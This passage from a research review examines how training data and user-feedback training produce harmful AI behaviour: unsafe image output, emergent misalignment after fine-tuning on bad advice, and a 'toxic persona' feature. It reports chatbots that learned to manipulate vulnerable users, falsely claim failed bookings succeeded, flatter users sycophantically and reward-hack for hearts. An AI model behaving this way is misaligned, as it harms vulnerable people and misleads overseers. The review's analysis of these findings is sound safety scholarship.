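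The 17-fold amplification also depends on the mix of prompts, and nine in ten prompts in this test were adversarial. With safe prompts, every model's rate of unsafe pictures was around 1%, which may be no more than the judge's errors. If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, the model trained on 1.2% unsafe pictures would have an overall rate of about 1.2%, which is no amplification.

The researchers fitted a curve to the results, with *p* as the unsafe percentage in training:

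output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

According to this curve, unsafe output levels off at about 27%, and a training share of 1.2% already produces half of the possible increase. The curve fits closely, but that is expected when a formula with four adjustable numbers is fitted to only seven data points. The steep start has better support from a separate set of runs, scored on 4,000 of the prompts. In those runs, unsafe output was 15.6% with no unsafe pictures in the training data, 18.4% with 0.6% and 20.0% with 1.2%. At a 1.2% share, a filter that caught half the unsafe pictures would therefore get only a little over a third of the benefit of catching them all.

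### Why the share mattered more than the number

In this experiment, unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe pictures in the collection, whereas about 250 planted documents were enough in the earlier experiment regardless of the amount of clean text around them. When the researchers put all 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million, raising their share from 1.2% to 9.6%, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they instead cut the collection to one million pictures but kept the unsafe share at 1.2%, or 12,000 pictures, unsafe output was 21.5%, too close to 20.6% to count as a real difference.

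Part of the explanation is that every model trained for the same number of steps and processed about 25.6 million pictures in total. A model with a smaller collection processed each picture more often, so at a given share of unsafe pictures, it processed them equally often whatever the size of the collection. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

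The number of harmless examples that match a prompt probably accounts for the rest. Nothing in the clean text matched the planted trigger phrase, but an image prompt about two people at a beach matches thousands of ordinary pictures, which weaken the influence of the unsafe ones. Ordinary text probably weakens the influence of a harmful forum's posts in the same way when a prompt uses everyday language.

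### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

The 16.6% floor could mean that the filter missed some unsafe pictures. To test this, the researchers added three more judges and removed every picture that any of the four flagged as unsafe. This removed 14.7% of the remaining collection but lowered the floor only to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered pictures, nearly all real photographs, did worse, at 23.1%.

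The most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless parts. It can learn to draw bodies from swimwear pictures and blood from medical ones, and a user can request both in one prompt. Chance also affects the results. When the researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and nearly all the others did some of the time.

Changing the text encoder helped more than stricter filtering. The encoder is a separate program that turns the words of a prompt into numbers for the generator. With an encoder trained to disregard unsafe meanings, the floor dropped to 9.6%.

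The exact floor is uncertain, since four judges rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same model's pictures unsafe. Across five training runs, the average was 17.7% when none of the training pictures were unsafe and 21.8% when 1.2% were, so the gap of about four points persisted. Tripling the model's size made little difference, with rates of 16.3% and 19.7% for the same two shares of unsafe training pictures. That comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

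Further training on safe pictures undid much of the gain. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that the four judges had rated safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the fully filtered model, about the same level as the 5% model before fine-tuning. In the model with the highest share, it rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes all pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones, so judges recognize more of them. If so, some of the increase comes from better image quality rather than a greater tendency to produce unsafe content, but viewers would still see more disturbing pictures.

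Self-harm was one of the rarest categories, with only about 200 of the 7.94 million training pictures. To reach the higher shares, the researchers copied equal numbers from each category, so they repeated these few pictures hundreds of times.

| Unsafe share in training | Self-harm share in training (approximate) | Pictures labeled self-harm, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 23 |
| 1.2% | 0.002% | 18 |
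| 5% | 0.4% | 82 |
| 9.6% | 0.9% | 60 |

Removing self-harm imagery at its natural level had no visible effect, and increasing its share roughly 400-fold only about tripled the output. However, the labels understate the problem because the judge gives each picture one main category and may label a self-harm picture as violence. In a sample from a nearly finished version of the fully filtered model, about 17% of the prompts on self-harm led to a picture that the judge considered unsafe, whether for self-harm or another reason.

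The researchers also ran their prompts on 17 freely downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe share rose by about six percentage points a year. Self-harm and hate rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. This pattern would fit developers filtering for nudity but not for the other categories, although some of the rise could also come from better models drawing any subject more recognizably.

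### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model's good behavior comes from its training data or from later training. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

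Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces one such model, with 501 billion parameters. It has sections on how the company selected web pages, on safety training and on child safety. The summary describes the pretraining data as 23.8 trillion "diverse, curated, high-quality tokens" and gives no figure for harmful text removed. Its main safety results are for the finished model, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures are averages over many kinds of harm, and the summary gives no separate figure for eating disorders.

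## Fine-tuning on harmful communities and harmful advice

Fine-tuning can partly undo the effect of a pretraining filter, as it did for the image generators. It can also teach a model the habits of a harmful community. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California deliberately fine-tuned a language model on tweets from a pro-eating-disorder community, and the model then wrote much like the community's members. Other teams have since found that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject, such as health or car repair, can lead it to give malicious answers on subjects that weren't in the training examples.

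### Training a model to write like a community

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, wanted researchers to be able to question a stand-in for an online community instead of surveying its members. They searched for terms about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users posted from October 2022 to March 2023. They built a network linking users who retweeted each other and used an algorithm to divide it into clusters.

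GPT-4 summarized 200 posts from each of the 20 largest clusters. The researchers used these summaries to discard three clusters as irrelevant and sort the other 17 into six communities. One promoted eating disorders, and another attacked people who promote them. The other four discussed a restrictive diet, weight-loss drugs, body image and healthy living.

The pro-eating-disorder community accounted for 38% of the users in the 20 clusters but 55% of the tweets. Its users averaged about 12 tweets each, compared with 1.5 among its critics. These shares depend on the search terms, so they don't measure the community's prevalence on Twitter. But they suggest that a model trained on the whole collection would learn far more from the community than from its critics.

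The researchers deleted links, hashtags, emojis and retweets, and kept up to 10,000 tweets per community. They chose the tweets that were most predictable to a language model trained on Twitter, which may have removed some of the group's coded language. They paired each tweet with one of 20 requests for a tweet, so the model learned to answer such requests as a member of the community would. They added 52,000 general instructions with answers to preserve the model's other abilities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 for each community. Tweets made up about 16% of the examples for the pro-eating-disorder copy. Training a copy took about three hours on four processors, so someone with bad intentions could afford to do the same.

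A model can appear to imitate a community by reciting its posts. To check for this, the researchers had each copy of the model write 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics and deleted any that shared too many words, in the same order, with a real tweet. They also counted how often the topic words appeared in the training data, and found only 33 mentions in the pro-eating-disorder community's 10,000 tweets. Deleting near-copies ensures the remaining tweets are new, but it hides how often the model recited. The word count is weaker evidence, because a tweet can express a longing to be thin without using any of the topic words.

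For comparison, the team prompted an ordinary copy of Llama 3 with 250 of a community's tweets and asked it to write another. An annotator with expertise in eating-disorder content judged 300 pairs of tweets, one from each method, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 248 (83%). This was one person's judgment, and the criteria included capitalization and slang as well as ideas. In an automatic test, a program trained to identify which community a real tweet came from scored 0.53 out of 1 on tweets from the fine-tuned copies and 0.40 on tweets from the prompted one. *Handle with CARE* (2026), which tested newer models on 207 Reddit communities, likewise reports that telling a model which community it belongs to does not reliably make the imitation more realistic.

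The evidence about harm is weaker. Two annotators labeled 360 real and generated tweets and agreed only moderately on which were harmful (0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed on the kind of harm for 41 tweets, an average of fewer than five for each combination of source and kind of harm. That is too few to show whether the fine-tuned copies amplified the communities' harmful posts or only reproduced them.

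### Giving the models a questionnaire made for people

Chu and colleagues then gave each copy questions from a standard eating-disorder screening questionnaire. Each copy answered every question 50 times, and the team kept the most common answer. The weight-concern score is the average of the answers to five of the questions, each converted to a number from 0 to 100. The table shows the published answers for three of the communities, converted to this scale.

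| Question | Pro-eating-disorder | Restrictive diet | Anti-eating-disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight, compared with other people | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Fear of gaining a little weight | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| How recently on a diet | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Importance of weight | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Feeling fat | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight-concern score | 45.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 |

The copies trained on the other three communities scored between 13.3 and 16.7, so the ranking is roughly what one would expect from the posts. But some of the answers make little sense. The pro-eating-disorder copy answered that it worried about its weight a little less than other people, and the copy trained on a dieting community answered that it had never been on a diet.

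The paper also applies its high-risk criteria inconsistently. Being at least moderately afraid of gaining weight is supposed to signal high risk. The anti-eating-disorder copy gave that answer, but the results list it as meeting none of the criteria. The dieting and body-image copies have identical published answers about extreme ways of controlling weight, yet only the dieting copy counts as high-risk on that criterion.

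Psychologists validated the questionnaire on people, who have a weight and a history of dieting to report. A model has neither, so its score can only reflect how likely its training text makes each answer. The team also didn't publish a score for Llama 3 before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much training on the tweets changed the score. Llama 3 is now an old model, and a newer one might imitate the communities better or change less with the same training.

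Chu and colleagues asked their models only for tweets and questionnaire answers. They did not test how the model fine-tuned on the pro-eating-disorder community would reply to someone who wanted help with a budget or a headache.

### Bad advice on one subject, malicious answers on others

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When they asked it unrelated questions, it sometimes said that it was willing to kill people or that it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, because nothing in the examples had taught the model to answer that way. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known rate of misbehavior, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterward for their interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had registered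 in advance, the model misbehaved only 6% of the time.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts, counting replies that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

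Training on wrong advice about any of the eight subjects led to harmful replies on other subjects, while training on correct advice did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gave the model no malicious text to copy. This suggests that the model had already learned the malicious behavior and that this training only made it more likely.

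### A "toxic persona" from pretraining

To find where the behavior came from, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model read pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. For each feature they calculated:

change = average activity on the test prompts after fine-tuning − average activity before

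They took the 1,000 features that rose most and steered the model with each, the technique that Li and colleagues used to make their 4chan model less toxic:

new activity = old activity + *α* × *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction in the network and *α* is the strength of the push. Ten features had especially strong effects on misbehavior. On web pages, the strongest activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activated on users trying to make a chatbot play a character without limits. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. Several of the other features activated on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

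Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning rewards bad health advice, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make that advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more probable. Similarly, when a user lingers on one dieting video, a video feed recommends whatever else the same audience watches.

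The steering results are good evidence that the feature affects behavior, but weaker evidence about which pages taught the model that feature, because the researchers did not retrain the model with any pages removed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad generalization from narrow data as contested.

### How much bad advice it takes, and how much good advice reverses it

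Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misbehavior appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and when three quarters were bad for insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still gave no malicious replies to the test prompts. A developer who monitored the feature could notice a problem that ordinary testing would miss.

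These numbers are much higher than the 250 documents that planted a trigger phrase in pretraining, probably because the correct examples here answered the same kinds of questions as the wrong ones and directly counteracted them. Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that shares below a quarter are safe, since earlier studies changed models' behavior with much smaller shares.

Reversing the effect took little training. The team trained the copy that had learned insecure code on secure code for 35 more steps, with four examples per step, and malicious replies fell to 0.1%. They count this as 120 examples, though 35 × 4 is 140. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

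However, the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Good advice on another subject seems to have stopped the bad behavior from spreading without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about such fast repairs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky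 advice misaligned the model again. The study used one model trained mainly on one subject, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason to match answer lengths when repeating that experiment.

### Repeat experiments in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each of those has more than 200 billion parameters.

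The models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misbehavior while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an "avoidable training artifact".

Their own results for medical advice don't support such a confident conclusion. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this while preserving 90% of what the model was meant to learn. This is partly because their test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training. On a separate test of truthfulness, only seven of the 12 got worse. For a developer worried about eating-disorder advice, though, the medical result is more relevant because both concern health.

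*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three common remedies reduced misbehavior, but it still reappeared in particular contexts, including some entirely harmless ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. An average over test prompts can therefore hide a high rate of misbehavior in particular contexts, as a platform's prevalence report does.

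Cleaner pretraining data does not seem to prevent fine-tuning on harmful advice from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained on four mixes of data, one of them filtered. The models began with quite different rates of misbehavior, but after fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, all four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers.

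### Real posts and machine-written examples

A language model wrote nearly all of the bad advice in these experiments, whereas people write forum posts. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written data, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to math problems. These models gave some malicious-looking replies, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded overly incoherent models, under 1% of replies were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. None of these datasets came from a harmful community, and the researchers leave open whether more clearly malicious human writing would have a stronger effect.

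*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers found features that cause misbehavior in four open models, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated those features most. Many of the pages were about villains, domination or abuse. The researchers turned 1,000 of these pages into two sets of question-and-answer examples. For one set, a language model tidied the page but kept its wording. For the other, it wrote a new answer inspired by the page. The table compares the results for Google's Gemma 3 with its result for bad medical advice.

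| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 machine-written examples of bad medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 new answers inspired by the pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 of the pages, tidied | 4.6% | 32.1% |

After fine-tuning on new answers inspired by randomly chosen pages, the model gave misaligned replies 4.0% of the time, so the subject of the pages contributed to the 10.4% rate. But fine-tuning on the pages' original wording mainly made the model incoherent. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the new answers had more effect because they read like a chatbot's replies or because a model had written them.

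If forum posts have the same effect as these pages, fine-tuning on them may teach a model the forum's style without making it malicious in general. Using a chatbot to turn the same posts into neat questions and answers might give a worse result. Chu and colleagues' data falls in between, since they paired real tweets with short requests and mixed them with 52,000 general examples. Vetter and colleagues also found that misalignment training weakened features for empathy and for responding to a crisis, so a model could become less helpful to someone in distress even if it never said anything malicious.

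Harmless human data can also strengthen a rare harmful pattern that a model already has. Wang and colleagues tested an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its replies to the test prompts were misaligned. In about half of those, it recommended suicide to someone who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the misaligned share up to threefold, mostly with the same kinds of replies. The researchers don't know whether other models would react this way, but the result shows that developers need to check the original model as well as the new data.

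*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model is fine-tuned on examples that are all appropriate in their original contexts but misbehaves in other contexts. Checking examples one at a time would miss this, just as checking individual home videos missed how YouTube was grouping them.

### What general chatbots tell people with eating disorders

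People who ask a chatbot about an eating disorder usually use a general model, not one fine-tuned on a harmful forum. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three such general models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, in *Food Noise & False Safety*. All three date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the chatbots most people use now.

The researchers built 11,712 prompts by combining a context with a request. In a neutral context, the user wanted to eat well or lose weight. In a risky one, the user disclosed an eating disorder, claimed to be a specialist, said a specialist had approved the question, or asked on behalf of an ill friend. Ordinary requests asked for a meal suggestion or for permission to eat a common food. Risky requests asked for a severely restricted meal plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food. Each model received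 every prompt as a single message with no earlier conversation.

A co-author of the paper, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies. The table shows the share rated unsafe, and each figure is based on 21 to 23 replies.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Neutral | Risky | 71% | 71% | 71% |
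| Risky | Ordinary | 91% | 0% | 43% |
| Risky | Risky | 68% | 0% | 39% |

Pucci and colleagues report that the clinician judged only 44.7% of the replies safe. According to their detailed results, that figure covers the 208 replies that gave advice, 93 of which were rated safe. The clinician also rated all 60 full refusals safe, which brings the overall share to 57%.

The rated sample contains fewer refusals than the full set. Qwen gave advice in all 45 rated replies to risky contexts, but across all the prompts it refused 46% of ordinary requests and 70% of risky requests in those contexts. If its refusals were safe and its advice was as bad as in the sample, the share of unsafe replies would fall from 91% to about 49% for ordinary requests and from 68% to about 21% for risky ones. For Llama, the same correction lowers the figure for risky requests in risky contexts from 39% to about 3%.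 Real users' requests may not resemble either set, since 83% of the prompts ask for permission to eat something.

Qwen's unsafe rate for ordinary requests is 49% in risky contexts, about 11 times its rate in neutral ones. This gap can arise even if the model's advice stays the same. A tip about smaller portions may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with anorexia, and Qwen often gave similar advice to both. Gemma adapted its responses much more when a user disclosed an illness, but it did as badly as the other models when someone asked for a severely restricted plan without mentioning one. People with eating disorders often hide their symptoms, so a safeguard that depends on disclosure will miss many of them.

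The clinician also found that 10 of the 268 rated replies opened with a recommendation to see a specialist and then gave the meal plan anyway. The cautious opening may make the advice look safer than it is. Claiming professional authority made Qwen considerably more likely to comply, while Gemma still mostly refused. Llama answered without refusing on 59% of the prompts that mentioned binge eating disorder, compared with 18% of those that mentioned anorexia nervosa. Some of those answers were probably harmless, since telling a user not to eat chalk, for example, also counted as answering.

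Refusing is not always the best reply, either. Other specialists the researchers consulted said that just sending an isolated person to an official fact sheet may not help, and that a chatbot should balance empathy with safety. They also said that some young patients already use chatbots for guidance and may falsely claim that a doctor approves of what they are doing.

The "food noise" in the title refers to intrusive thoughts about food. To measure language that might provoke such thoughts, the researchers searched the replies for listed words, which appeared in most replies to neutral prompts. But the lists include "fresh", "natural" and many common vegetables, so almost any meal suggestion would count. The clinician's ratings are much better evidence of harm.

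Pucci and colleagues suggest that models learn some of this behavior from online communities that treat disordered eating as normal. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the contents of web collections and did not test it. Much of the advice the clinician objected to, such as counting calories and avoiding "unhealthy" foods, is also common in ordinary diet writing, which makes up far more of the web than pro-eating-disorder forums. The researchers also cite press reports that Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, hosted chatbots that encouraged anorexia. Instructions to play such a character could produce that behavior even in a model that had seen very little forum text.

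A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differed only in whether it included the forum posts, then give both the same prompts. Giving the 11,712 prompts to Chu and colleagues' six fine-tuned models would take less compute. It would show how fine-tuning on thousands of concentrated community posts affects a chatbot's advice, but not how such posts affect it when they make up a much smaller share of pretraining data.

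## Training a chatbot on user ratings when few users are vulnerable

A chatbot can learn to encourage self-destructive behavior even if its training data contain no harmful posts or bad advice, as long as some users want that encouragement and rate it highly. In 2024, researchers simulated this kind of training and found that even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. Companies have since described training on real users' reactions, but their published results are mostly about the average user.

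### Four simulated services

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model wrote 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and a third played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers picked conversations with especially high or low ratings and trained the model to make replies like the high-rated ones more likely and replies like the low-rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

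| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to act on a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

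At first, every simulated user's ratings rewarded this behavior, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. Some of the settings were artificial. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot higher, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

They then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which a short background note described each user. The notes made vulnerable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The other users seemed independent and did not reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot still encouraged their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not make vulnerable users seem gullible,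 so the chatbot could rely on other differences between the groups.

### Why it pays to manipulate only a few people

Suppose an honest reply earns a rating of 0.5 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 1 from the vulnerable 2% of users and −1 from the rest.

| The chatbot's behavior | Vulnerable 2% | Other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Manipulates everyone | 1 | −1 | −0.96 |
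| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the average rating, but manipulating only the vulnerable ones raises the average from 0.50 to 0.51, which a developer would see as a tiny improvement. Training, however, adjusts the model using individual conversations, and in a conversation with a vulnerable user the manipulative reply gets twice the reward of the honest one. If the vulnerable group were 0.15% of users, the average would rise only to 0.50075, but the reward for manipulating each of them would be just as large.

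The chatbot also has to identify which users are vulnerable. If *q* is the probability that a user is vulnerable, manipulation earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds 0.5 only when *q* is above 75%. Since only one user in 50 is vulnerable, a cue would have to be about 147 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to raise *q* that high. The background notes in the simulation may have provided such a cue. Real people give much less consistent signals, although a long conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones can reveal a lot.

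The chatbot needs less certainty that a user is vulnerable when the manipulation is milder. If the other 98% rated a flattering reply at 0.4 instead of −1, flattery would raise the expected rating whenever *q* was above about 17%, and a cue only ten times as common among vulnerable users as among others would be enough. If they rated it at 0.49, the chatbot would get a slightly higher average rating by flattering everyone than by flattering no one. The same training method can therefore produce a hidden problem for a few users or a visible one for all of them, depending on how much the majority dislikes the behavior.

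A chatbot usually has less opportunity to target individuals when paid raters, rather than users, rate its replies. Williams and colleagues point out that the model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users do the rating, their messages give the model information about who will judge the reply.

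### Safety data and model judges as remedies

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. A developer who relied on those tests could conclude that the safety examples had worked.

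The tests were also poor at detecting the original problem. Training on ratings often left the scores unchanged even when every simulated user rewarded manipulation. When only 2% did, the scores were the same as before training. General test questions are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies, just as they are unlikely to contain the harmful forum's slang.

The second remedy used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Judges often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage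 people from traveling, which the judge was less likely to detect.

The judges removed most of the openly harmful conversations from the therapy and politics settings, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior there from borderline replies that passed the check. A filter that is right about nearly every reply can therefore leave a consistent bias in the remaining replies, and repeated training can strengthen that bias.

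Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers prompted a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small Llama model. But all of these models date from 2024, and all of the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This is some evidence that models can learn to manipulate the people whose ratings they are trained on, but it doesn't show that real ratings lead a chatbot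 to single out vulnerable users.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

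The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy generally. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

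Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test and let concerns about behavior block a release even when user ratings were good.

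This case supports the simulation's claim that ratings can reward a model for pleasing people at their expense, but not its claim about targeting. Many people noticed the change within days, and OpenAI did not report whether vulnerable users received worse replies than others. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

### Meta's experiments with users' reactions

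OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show the effect of the ratings alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji, which users did for about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

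| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores.

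The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where many users are probably lonely or distressed. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which could matter to someone who has just said they are having a terrible day. But Han and colleagues reported results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were, so we can't tell whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

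Even this large test could easily have missed an effect on a small group. If hearts had doubled for 2% of the prompts and stayed the same for the rest, the overall rate would have risen from 0.100% to 0.102%. With a million prompts for each version, the margin of error is about 0.009 percentage points, more than four times that increase.

Meta used such signals more cautiously in the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The team relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. It also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. The paper describes using them in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

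A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in a live test, engagement fell by 2.9% among the people who used it. The team now treats unusually high reward scores as a warning. This is a sensible check for flaws that put off the average user, but it is less likely to catch manipulation that makes a small group use the chatbot more, because the week-long tests measured success by engagement.

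### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT's weekly users whose messages showed three kinds of warning sign that they might be vulnerable. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
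|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, whereas the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warns that all the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when something is this rare.

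These figures show how many people in distress may be using ChatGPT, but not how many it harmed. Some may have received good advice they would not have looked for elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people had been receiving such a reply each week, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000 people a week receiving one.

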